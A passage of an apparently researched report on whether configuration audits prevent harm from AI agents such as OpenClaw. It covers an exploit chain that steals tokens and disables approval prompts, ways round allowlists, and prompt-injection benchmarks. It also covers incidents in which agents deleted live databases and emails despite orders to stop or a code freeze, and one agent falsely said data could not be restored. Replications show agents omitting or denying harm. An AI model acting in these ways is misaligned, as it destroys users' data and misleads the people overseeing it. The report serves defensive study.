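1. The owner visits a malicious web page. It opens OpenClaw's control panel through a link that names the attacker's server as the gateway.
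2. The panel connects to that server immediately and sends it the owner's access token.
3. The attacker can't reach the real gateway from outside, so a script on the malicious page connects to it from the owner's browser. OpenClaw didn't check which website such a connection came from.
4. With the stolen token, the script turns off approval prompts and moves commands out of the sandbox.
5. The script runs any command it likes on the owner's computer.

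GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) confirms that attackers could exploit the flaw on gateways that listened only on loopback, because the owner's browser made the outgoing connection. The official US record, NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected.

An owner with strict settings could therefore lose control of the computer by opening one web page. An outside scan would have found nothing, and every setting an audit checked could have been correct. The number of exposed gateways is also a poor guide to how many people were at risk, since depthfirst notes that most users run OpenClaw on their own machine, where it can't be reached from the internet.

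The flaw may have caused little harm. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed it on 3 February and recorded only a proof of concept, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). CISA also judged that attackers could not automate the attack, presumably because someone has to open the page, but that a successful attack would give them total control.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 OpenClaw security advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026. Of these, 121 concerned the gateway, including 7 critical and 47 high-severity ones. Another 119 concerned the connections to chat services, and 77 concerned the rules for which commands may run.

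The last two groups affect protections that an audit recommends turning on. A recurring fault in the chat advisories was that the software recognised senders by details they could change, such as a name, so a stranger could pose as someone on the list of approved senders. The list of approved commands had a similar weakness. The software checked commands by their text, so attackers could disguise a forbidden command by splitting it across lines or abbreviating an option. In both cases, an audit would correctly report that the list was in place, even though attackers could bypass it.

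Better settings would have helped with some of the rest. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the strength of the sandbox, the subject of 39 advisories, depended entirely on the operator's configuration of the container software, which the self-audit has rules to check.

Advisory totals reflect what researchers chose to examine and what a project accepts as a flaw. Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the text that the model reads, but OpenClaw dismisses reports that describe only prompt injection. The totals also depend on who keeps the list. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) cites public trackers that listed just over 100 advisories by April, only about ten of which had entries in the standard CVE catalogue. A scanner that matches versions against that catalogue would have missed most of the known flaws.

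Users' complaints have a different emphasis. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) found 521 weaknesses in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw. It classed 35.3% as access problems (such as overly broad permissions), 18.4% as exposure and 16.7% as injection. The first two groups overlap heavily with what a self-audit checks. But people post about faults they have noticed, and a bad permission is much easier to notice than a parsing error.

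Tool servers also have coding flaws. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimated that between 600 and 1,650 of some 19,000 MCP server repositories (3.1% to 8.6%) contain exploitable vulnerabilities. An operator could configure one of these servers perfectly and still be open to attack.

### Which check finds which exposure

| Exposure | Self-audit | Outside probe | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway on the internet with no login | Finds it | Finds it | Change the setting |
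| Very short gateway password | Finds it, in recent versions | Only by guessing the password | Change the setting |
| Loopback gateway behind a public proxy | Can warn, but not confirm | Finds it | Close or secure the proxy |
| Agent that nobody remembers | Only if someone runs it there | Finds it, if the scan covers that address | Remove the agent |
| Browser attack on a loopback gateway | Only by checking the version | Misses it | Install the patch |
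| Approved list that attackers can get around | Reports the list as present | Misses it | Install the patch |

Internet scans miss webhooks (web addresses that start an agent when another program calls them) unless the scanner already knows the address, but webhooks are visible in the agent's settings. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on thousands of agents that the security company Arrakis examined inside its customers' systems. Of these, 22.9% had at least one trigger that couldn't properly verify requests, and in some cases anyone who knew the address could start the agent.

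A firm that scans only its own registered addresses will also miss an assistant that an employee runs on a personal cloud account, as CyberDesserts points out.

The small firm with the mail assistant can run a basic outside probe in a minute. An employee switches a phone to the mobile network and tries to open the gateway's address, ideally after every change to the network or proxy. An update fixes the vulnerability but may leave a stolen token valid, so depthfirst advised owners who suspected a leak to replace their tokens as well.

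## What caused the recorded agent incidents

Incident records start from cases where something went wrong, while an internet scan counts the agents that strangers can reach, harmed or not. Three collections cover agents in particular. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), part of the ROGUE-AI project, catalogues incidents in which an agent's own action did the damage. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects public disclosures of many kinds, including attacks on AI systems. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) sorts complaints about OpenClaw from Reddit and GitHub.

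| | ROGUE-AI catalogue | Agent Incident Registry | OpenClaw reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Incidents in which an agent acted | Public disclosures | Weaknesses described in posts and issues |
| Entries | 199 | 487 | 521, from 342 reports |
| Entries with real harm | 72 | 184 | Not recorded |
| AI system as the target | Left out | 69 entries | Included |
| Largest group | Wrong target (23 of the 72 harms) | Attacks (44 of the 81 harms by generative agents) | Access problems (35.3%) |

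Depending on the collection, the main cause of incidents appears to be careless agents, attackers or bad permissions. The collections disagree mostly because they count different things.

### Harm without an attacker

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to search for incidents, check each one against the most detailed source they could open, and label its cause. The searches found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The checks led to corrections in 76 records and found two that conflicted with their sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

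The final catalogue has 199 incidents. Of these, 72 did harm in real use, 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 28 come from vendors' own evaluations, and 10 come from reports on attack campaigns. The two largest groups have very little in common:

| | Harm in real use | Demonstrated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 72 | 89 |
| With an attacker | 10 | 88 |
| Prompt injection | 2 | 76 |

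The most common cause of real harm was a wrong target, with 23 incidents. In these, the agent took an ordinary action on the wrong database or folder, or with the wrong recipient or amount. One agent transferred about $441,000 in cryptocurrency because a token amount was in the wrong unit. Another 21 incidents involved unchecked authority, where the agent did roughly what someone had asked but took a serious step that a human process would have held for confirmation. For example, coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public code repositories under employees' accounts. In ten more incidents, the agent went beyond the scope of its task ("goal overreach"), and in seven it broke an explicit rule. The most common harm was data loss, which occurred in 32 of the 72 incidents.

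The finding that most incidents had no attacker holds even if a few labels are wrong. A model relabelled the 72 incidents without access to the original labels, and its labels matched the originals on whether there was an attacker in 66 of them. Even if the other six all had an attacker, 56 incidents would still have had none. The check was not fully independent, though, because the same model had been used to settle disputes during the original labelling.

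The count of attacks may be low partly because some go unnoticed. Someone whose photos disappear finds out quickly and can complain online, but a firm whose mail assistant leaks invoices may never know. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) also describes few documented attacks on deployed AI systems. It cites studies from 2023 and 2024, when far fewer agents were in use, in which attackers preferred cheaper and more reliable methods such as phishing, credential theft and compromising a supplier. If that preference still holds, attackers are more likely to steal an agent's credentials than to manipulate its model.

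### What the ROGUE-AI catalogue leaves out

Wang and colleagues exclude incidents caused by a vendor's own infrastructure. These incidents can come from an unlocked database or a control page without a login, which are among the easiest faults for a configuration audit to find. Their catalogue therefore undercounts the harm that audits are best placed to prevent.

Of the 244 incidents that Wang and colleagues verified, 45 did not qualify, for several reasons. If all 45 had been attacks that did real harm, the share of harm without an attacker would fall from 86% to 53%. The share might be lower still if the count included events in which no agent took an action, such as the theft of a database full of agents' keys. These events don't meet the project's definition of an incident, so the searches weren't designed to find them.

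Wang and colleagues' method of assigning causes also hides some configuration faults. When a report gives several causes, they choose the one closest to the agent's decision. If an agent deletes the wrong database, they label the incident "wrong target", even if the agent should never have had a password for that database. They use "unchecked authority" only when no other label fits, so more than 21 of the 72 incidents may have involved excessive permissions.

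Wang and colleagues recommend least privilege to limit the harm from wrong targets and unchecked authority, which together make up 44 of the 72 incidents (61%). That share is a reasonable first estimate of how much of the harm tighter permissions might have reduced. But it includes cases where the agent needed the permission for its task, or where nobody could have tightened it without changing the product.

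### Attacks and AI systems as targets

Kumar and colleagues cast a wider net. They searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability databases, court records and the press, for disclosures from 2022 to 5 September 2026. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records, which they sorted by the role the AI system played:

| Role of the AI system | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 (33%) |
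| The AI system was the target | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| A person acted on its output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| It only produced a response | 2 | 0 |

A catalogue limited to agents' actions would omit the 69 records in the second row. In one of them, researchers found 11,908 exposed credentials that still worked, and the affected vendors had to revoke or replace keys. Events like this don't involve a bad decision by a model, but a scan for exposed credentials might prevent them.

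The registry has 336 records in which a generative agent acted, and 81 of these involved real harm. Of the 81, 44 (54%) were attacks, 34 (42%) were failures without an adversary, and three came from security research. The share involving an attacker was lower in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, at 14% of real harms.

Part of the gap arises because the registry includes attackers who run agents themselves, while Wang and colleagues exclude agents that did what a malicious owner wanted. The dates covered also matter. The ROGUE-AI catalogue lists 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from January to October 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. A collection that starts in 2022 and stops in early September 2026 gives less weight to the recent surge in accidents.

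Neither collection measures how often agents fail. Kumar and colleagues stress that their counts depend on who publishes incident reports. One security researcher's website is the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Excluding them raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which gives it an interest in what the records show.

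The registry's biggest limitation for judging audits is that it lacks information about agents' settings. The field for an agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487 records, and for 390 of them the sources don't describe how any protective control performed. Nobody can use the registry to count how many harmful agents had too much permission, or how many would have passed an audit. Wang and colleagues also found that the reports they used seldom included the system prompt, agent framework or model version.

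### Complaints about OpenClaw

Access problems (35.3%) and exposure of sensitive data (18.4%) are the two largest groups of weaknesses in the OpenClaw reports. This seems encouraging for the use of configuration audits.

The reports mix real losses with warnings. One owner complained that OpenClaw had sent Discord and Instagram messages without permission, and another said it used about two million tokens in six hours by retrying a task overnight. But one post passed on news of "900+ exposed Clawdbot gateways", and another warned of what a malicious email "could" do. Akhond and colleagues treat the posts as reports of concerns, not as confirmed vulnerabilities.

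The percentages also give more weight to posts that list many faults. Reddit posts reported an average of about two weaknesses, and GitHub issues about one. One Reddit post listed an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, passwords in plain text and poor logging, which reads much like the output of a self-audit. If users describe their worries in terms of the settings that audits check, a high count for those settings doesn't show that they cause the most harm.

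### Six cases

The collections contain little data on settings, so the best evidence comes from individual incidents with detailed accounts. The six below vary widely in cause, but they aren't a representative sample, so the number in which an audit would have helped can't be used to estimate how often audits would help in general. EchoLeak was a demonstration, with no documented harm to customers.

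The right rule is also easy to name after an incident. A rule that would have fired beforehand may fire just as often on agents that never have an incident, and incident records don't include those agents for comparison. The last column therefore applies only the contribution test, and each entry is a judgement about whether a better setting would have reduced the harm in that case.

| Case | What the settings showed | Rule that would have fired | Would the repair have prevented the harm? |
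|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | One database for development and live use | Agent can change live data during development | Almost certainly |
| DataTalks.Club | Live database without deletion protection | Cloud rule requiring deletion protection | Probably |
| OpenClaw mail | Agent could delete mail without approval | Deletion without an enforced approval step | Almost certainly |
| Moltbook | No rules on who could read or change each row | Public database without row-level rules | Yes, for this exposure |
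| EchoLeak | Outside mail, private data and a channel out | Dangerous combination of abilities | Yes, but at a high cost in usefulness |
| Salesloft Drift | Customer accepted the agent's token from any address | Token without address restrictions | Probably, for that customer |

The OpenClaw case was the only one in which the main fault was clearly in the settings of the owner's own agent. The others involved a cloud account, a vendor's product or a connected service, which a self-audit of the agent would usually not cover.

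### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database while building an app for Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which bars any changes to the code, and by SaaStr's count had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually, according to Fortune (2025).

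The code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent had enough access to ignore it. The preview and live versions of the app also used the same database. SaaStr calls this the biggest problem and admits that the team had never imagined the two versions would share one. Wang and colleagues also treated the shared database as the cause when they rebuilt the incident.

A rule against giving a development agent write access to live data would have caught this. But Replit set up its apps this way by default at the time, so the rule would have flagged Replit apps in general, and a check for changes from the default would have missed the fault. The real fix was up to Replit. SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development and live databases to prevent such deletions "categorically".

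According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database, a restriction that would have stopped the deletion of Lemkin's records. But an agent's mistake in development could still destroy live data if the owner publishes the app without checking, because Replit then applies any changes to the development database's structure, including deleted tables and columns, to the live database.

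The DataTalks.Club deletion in February 2026 involved more steps. Alexey Grigorev runs an online course platform on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he describes using Claude Code to add a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a list of the resources it manages in a "state file". The incident unfolded as follows:

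1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform found no record of his existing systems and started creating duplicates.
2. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. While the agent worked, he copied over an archive from his old computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources.
4. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.
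5. The agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, as this would be "cleaner and simpler". The command deleted the live database, the network and the servers, along with the automatic backups.

AWS found a remaining backup and restored the database about 24 hours later. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows of course answers.

An audit of the agent's settings could have flagged its freedom to run Terraform commands. Claude Code lets users control when it asks for approval before acting (Fortune, 2026). But an approval prompt might not have helped much. Grigorev saw the agent's plan to run the destroy command and let it continue because the plan seemed logical. He didn't know that the state file had changed, and a prompt that showed only the command wouldn't have included that information.

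Deletion protection on the database would probably have worked better. Terraform's command would have failed when it tried to delete the database, whatever Grigorev believed about the state file. He turned the protection on afterwards in both Terraform and AWS, but notes that an explicit command can still remove it. An agent with broad cloud access might do that to finish its task. A credential that couldn't delete databases or change their protection would have prevented that too.

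Other preventive steps had little to do with audit rules. Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He now stores the state file in shared cloud storage, keeps backups outside Terraform, and tests every day that he can restore one. He no longer lets agents run his Terraform commands.

### An instruction lost from an inbox

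Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw assistant to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the conversation to fit within the model's limits. According to Yue, whom Willison quotes, the assistant lost her original instruction during compaction.

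The assistant then started deleting emails. In the screenshots on Willison's blog, Yue sends increasingly urgent messages over three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while the assistant keeps running commands. Wang and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue told other users she had already removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the assistant's files. An auditor reading only those files might have considered them cautious, but would have missed the one rule that mattered, because it was in the conversation, where the software could discard it.

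The effective fix is an approval step that the software enforces before each deletion. Compaction can't remove that step, and the assistant can still delete the emails Yue selects. Read-only access would also have prevented the loss, but then the assistant couldn't have done the second half of the job.

OpenClaw's audit might not have prompted either repair. The closest check in the December 2026 catalogue is the warning about full command execution, which seems not to appear if the owner has never changed the default. The small firm's mail assistant could have the same accident if its settings let it delete mail and the requirement to ask first was only in its instructions.

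### An open database behind a social network

In early 2026 the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the main database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Fortune (2026), the exposed data included thousands of private messages, over 35,000 email addresses and the access keys of 1.5 million agents. Wiz found that most of these agents belonged to people running fleets of bots, so the number of agents overstates how busy the site was.

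The incident happened because Moltbook's database lacked one protection, rules on which rows each visitor could read or change. Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a database service whose public key appears in a website's code by design. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the key is safe to publish if those rules are in place. Without them, anyone with the key can access the whole database.

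Audits handle this sort of fault well because a program can check whether the rules exist without information about the site's purpose or its agents' behaviour. The repair also works against every visitor, whatever their intentions. Moltbook secured the database after Wiz reported the problem, according to SecurityBrief UK. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, had said that he "didn't write one line of code" for the site, so he may not have known that it needed such rules.

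The agents' owners couldn't have found Moltbook's open database by checking their own settings. Even a perfectly configured agent would have had its Moltbook key in it. Some private messages also contained keys for other services, such as OpenAI's. Strangers could change the data too, so they could probably have planted instructions in posts that other people's agents would read.

Moltbook also shows why exposure and harm should be counted separately. Wiz proved that the data was exposed, but not that a criminal took any of it.

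### EchoLeak and the price of the repair

In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data. The victim didn't need to click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question, and Copilot then retrieved the email while answering. The flaw, named EchoLeak, is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Kumar and colleagues class it as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer, although the title of the paper describing it calls it a "real-world" exploit.

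Copilot had all three abilities in Willison's lethal trifecta. It could read private data, receive email from strangers, and send data out through its replies. An audit rule that checks for this combination would have flagged Copilot, but it would also flag nearly any useful assistant that reads outside email.

Stopping Copilot from reading email from outside the firm would have blocked this attack, but it would also make the assistant much less useful to many firms. A better fix is to block the specific route by which the data leaves. That depends on how Microsoft builds the product, which customers can't easily inspect. The choice of model also matters. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt EchoLeak, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the planted requests as attacks and refused them.

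### Stolen tokens from a chat agent

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, where many firms keep their sales and support records. In August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. Google's threat researchers reported that the attackers searched this data for passwords and cloud keys. Salesloft later said the attackers had got into its GitHub account months earlier, and from there reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

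The attackers used genuine tokens, so Salesforce treated them as Drift, and they did not need to fool the chat agent's model. An audit of a customer's Drift settings would have shown an ordinary connection to a well-known supplier. An audit of the customer's Salesforce account could have reported that the connection had broad access to data, or that Salesforce would accept its token from any internet address.

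Fixing the second fault seems to have protected at least one customer. Okta, which sells login and identity services, said that someone tried to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed because the request came from an unapproved address. This is the closest thing in the six cases to a comparison between deployments with and without a fault, although a security company probably differs from other customers in many ways. The address restriction couldn't have prevented the theft of the tokens from Salesloft.

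## Experiments that change one setting and measure harm

Okta's address restriction seems to have stopped an attack, but nobody can rerun that attack without the restriction to confirm this. In an experiment, researchers can run the same agent on the same task with and without a suspected fault and compare how often harm follows, which is the most direct way to apply the contribution test.

Wang and colleagues ran such experiments on 96 of the incidents in their catalogue. Their AI agents built 108 offline copies of these incidents, called replications. Nearly all have a matched control, a second version without the fault named as the cause in the incident report.

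### The shared database, with and without the fault

The replication of the Replit deletion works as follows:

1. An AI agent breaks the report down into a claim. While fixing a bug during a code freeze, an agent ran tests that used the live database, and this destroyed live records.
2. A second agent builds the incident condition. The system prompt declares a code freeze, and the user reports that a search for executives is broken. A file in the project explains that the preview, test and live versions share one database. Setting up the tests recreates the table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records.
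3. The same agent builds the matched control, where the tests create their tables in a temporary database.
4. Code checks the pair. A deliberately reckless script must cause harm in the incident condition and never in the control, and the two versions may differ only in the fault.
5. Five models from four vendors attempt the task several times in each version.
6. Code inspects the database afterwards to decide whether harm occurred. The agent's own account doesn't count, because agents often leave the harm out. Across the replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied it in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

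For a given model M, the effect of the fault is

τ_M = Pr(harm | fault present) − Pr(harm | fault absent)

The researchers decide which sessions have the fault, so differences between careful and careless owners can't distort the comparison.

The models wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. Sharing the database therefore contributes to this kind of loss, but how much depends on the model. GPT-5.6-luna kept the records in all 60 of its repeat sessions. Wang and colleagues also ran the replication in two commercial products, Codex CLI and Claude Code. Both asked for permission because of the code freeze, and neither deleted anything in three sessions. An audit rule against shared databases would flag a real fault that some agents never trigger.

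### Results across the replications

Over all 108 replications, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions. The rates varied a good deal with the cause of the original incident:

| Cause of the original incident | Replications | Harm with the fault, by model | Harm in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or altered component | 13 | 49% to 73% | 0% |
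| Serious action without a check | 19 | 29% to 44% | 0% to 3% |
| Wrong target | 10 | 17% to 21% | 0% |
| Instruction from an untrusted source | 43 | 0% to 28% | 0% to 1% |

Malicious components did the most harm because the user had asked for them. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, ran a malicious skill's installer in all three of its main sessions. This somewhat supports audit rules on which plugins an agent may load, but a list of permitted plugins helps only if it excludes the malicious one.

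These rates don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, since each replication starts from a case that went wrong. Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of replications, but that figure includes later rounds with older models or added details. In the main runs, none of the five models caused harm in 51 of the 108 replications. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could run 63 of the replications and caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same 63.

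Many of the faults aren't in the settings. Codex CLI and Claude Code each ran ten replications of destructive actions, and both caused harm in only one. In every session of that replication, they deleted files that were empty placeholders for documents stored in iCloud. No audit rule described so far would have warned the owner.

Two of the experiments changed a setting that an audit could read. One rebuilt an attack in which a tool's description changes after the user has approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a hash of the description, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. This is very strong evidence that the setting affects harm, but it covers only one setting and one attack.

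The other experiment recreated the start of a July 2026 incident. In that incident, OpenAI's evaluation agents began coordinating on a message board, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each run of the experiment had 70 agents, half of them without the key their task required. When one line of the configuration listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. When the line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. No agent got a key from another in either version, so the experiment shows that the line affects coordination but not that it leads to an attack.

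### Defences and what they cost

Wang and colleagues also tested defences taken from the incident reports or from the vendors' repairs. For some of them they wrote an adapted version of the replication, in which the harmful action takes a different form. Adding up the five models' sessions gives these totals:

| Defence | Harm in the original version | Harm in the adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
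| Allowlists, blocklists, limited credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The totals don't show how much harm the same replications caused without a defence. Some may have been harmless even without one, so the low numbers probably make all four kinds of defence look more effective than they are.

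Checks that match the text of an action worked poorly when the action changed form. One check scanned outgoing messages for account balances, but the adapted request asked for them in an attachment, which the check did not scan. IBM's *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* likewise found that a command allowlist that looked restrictive did not confine the agent. An audit that gives credit for an allowlist is therefore rewarding a fairly weak protection.

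Separate credentials should do better, but Wang and colleagues pool the results for separate credentials, allowlists and caps, so there is no figure for separate credentials alone. Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however well it reasons. That is convincing for the missing credential, but the agent may hold another one that reaches the same data.

The perfect score for confirmation depends on an unusually good approver. The simulated user accepted only actions requested in the task. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* reports that Anthropic found people accepted about 93% of permission prompts. It also reports that Anthropic's automatic alternative, which lets a classifier decide, missed 17% of 52 actions that went too far.

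Confirmation can also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna finished the user's task in 40% of sessions without a defence but in only 26% with confirmation, perhaps because it waited for an answer or the simulated user refused a step it needed. The other four models finished more often with confirmation than without, but these figures pool different replications, so the rise doesn't show that confirmation helped them. With data tracking, GPT-5.6-luna finished 67% of its tasks, so that defence looks like the best combination of safety and usefulness in these tests.

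### Written rules and warnings

An audit can easily check whether an agent's instructions include a safety rule. Wang and colleagues tested how much such rules help by taking, for each model, 7 to 11 replications it had usually failed and changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Sessions with harm, by model |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Irrelevant note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
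| Safe method available but not mentioned | 67% to 100% |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| Note stating the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |

Repeating the rule did little because the agents mostly didn't recognize that it applied. In 164 harmful sessions of two models, the agent never mentioned the hazard before acting, although a tool output had already revealed it in 64 of them. A note that the tests would drop the live database worked much better, cutting harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

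An audit might help here, because someone has to know about the hazard before they can write that note. If the audit finds that the tests use the live database, that finding could go to the agent as well as to the operator. It would have to include the consequence, since stating the fact alone left harm above 50% for every model.

Instructions seem to work better against prompt injection. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions in files, program output and other material that agents read while working at a command line. On a subset of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable, adding an instruction to resist injection cut the attacks' average success rate across five models from 58.2% to 14.3%. Labeling outside content cut it by 32.5 percentage points. Two separate guard models, which screen text for attacks, left it at about 44%.

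The anti-injection instruction also changed task completion, which rose by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B. An operator who adds the instruction to satisfy an audit should check that the agent still completes its tasks.

### Small models and old models

OpenClaw's audit rates a model of up to 300 billion parameters as critical if it also has unsafe access to tools. Nguyen and colleagues' main results allow a rough test of the size part of this rule. They attacked 19 models in 26,220 runs without defences, and a language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. The audit reads a model's size from its name, so it is possible to work out which of the 19 it would flag. A selection:

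| Model | OpenClaw's size rule | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Flags it | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Flags it | 25.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Flags it | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Flags it | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Passes it | 41.9% |
| GPT-5 | Passes it | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Passes it | 12.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | Passes it | 8.4% |

The rule would flag seven of the 19 models. Attacks succeeded an average of 20.2% of the time against those seven and 19.2% against the 12 it would pass. That gap depends on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose low rate of 3.2% came from runs that a spending limit had cut short. Without it, the other 11 passing models average 20.7%, slightly higher than the flagged models. On this benchmark, the rule essentially fails to pick out vulnerable models.

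Part of the reason may be that small models perform poorly in general, including at carrying out attacks. Llama-3.2-3B finished only 17.5% of its tasks when it was not under attack. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a step the job required, carried it out competently, and then finished the user's task.

Small models do much worse when obeying an attacker takes little skill. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write compliance documents, and injections succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The rate was 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the small models, had a rate of 85.5% in this test but 22.0% in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark. Qwen3-4B's ranking also varies between tests, and it was the most vulnerable model in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*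 (2026). The three small models in the compliance test are also much older than Claude Sonnet 5, so its results can't separate the effect of size from that of age.

Comparisons within one vendor's range come closer to isolating size. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and hide the attack from the user. Among the Claude 4.5 models, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus, the largest, 1.0% against Sonnet and 1.3% against Haiku, the smallest, which is the order the rule predicts. Yet attacks had the highest success rate, 8.5%, against Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's flagship at the time. Across the 13 models, scores on a hard science test were only weakly related to robustness (r = −0.31, p = 0.3), and the vendor mattered more.

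A model's generation can matter far more than its size. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and two government institutes, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against its successor in the same small tier, Haiku 5.5, and 1.0% against the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026). Upgrading to the newer small model therefore achieved most of the reduction that moving to the large one would have.

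Newer models aren't always safer, though. *Bad Memory* (2026) planted instructions in agents' memory files. GPT-5.5 protected credentials better than GPT-5.2 did, but it obeyed an instruction to promote a particular brand in all ten trials, compared with four of ten for GPT-5.2. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), attacks that exploited how websites register tools with an agent worked almost every time on both old and new models.

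The setting around the model matters too. Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness was mostly in operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded 24.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% in coding. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 at a rate of 31.5% without Anthropic's added safeguards and 0.5% with them. In coding, the safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%. These comparisons keep the model fixed, so they are better evidence about a setting than any comparison between models. They are also the vendor's own tests, and an operator who builds an agent on the bare model may not get the same safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on the later Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios.

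The part of OpenClaw's rule about "powerful tools" has a better basis than the part about model size, because a hijacked model can do only what its tools allow. A rule based on a model's measured injection rate for the kind of work the agent does would be more useful than one that checks for "8b" in the model's name. Even a simple warning about outdated models, like the one OpenClaw used to list, would fit these results better than the size check.

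Moving the small firm's mail assistant from an old 8-billion-parameter model to a current one is probably worthwhile. But the reasoning behind the finding that prompts the change is partly wrong, because the same finding would apply, with equal severity, to a new small model that resists injection well.

### Tighter permissions and lost work

Many audit rules are based on the principle of least privilege, but the closest experiments to a direct test of it measure something slightly different from harm. *PRISM*, which removes tools that a task turns out not to need, reduced the "blast radius", a measure of how far damage could spread. Task success did not fall significantly compared with full permissions (p = 0.21), although this result can't rule out a small loss. *PRISM* also had a smaller blast radius than a system with handwritten policies. According to *PRISM*, such policies tend to break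 tasks that their writers didn't anticipate.

A smaller blast radius limits what an attacker or a confused agent could do, but blast radius doesn't measure how many harmful events occur. Removing tools the agent would never have misused shrinks the blast radius without reducing harm.

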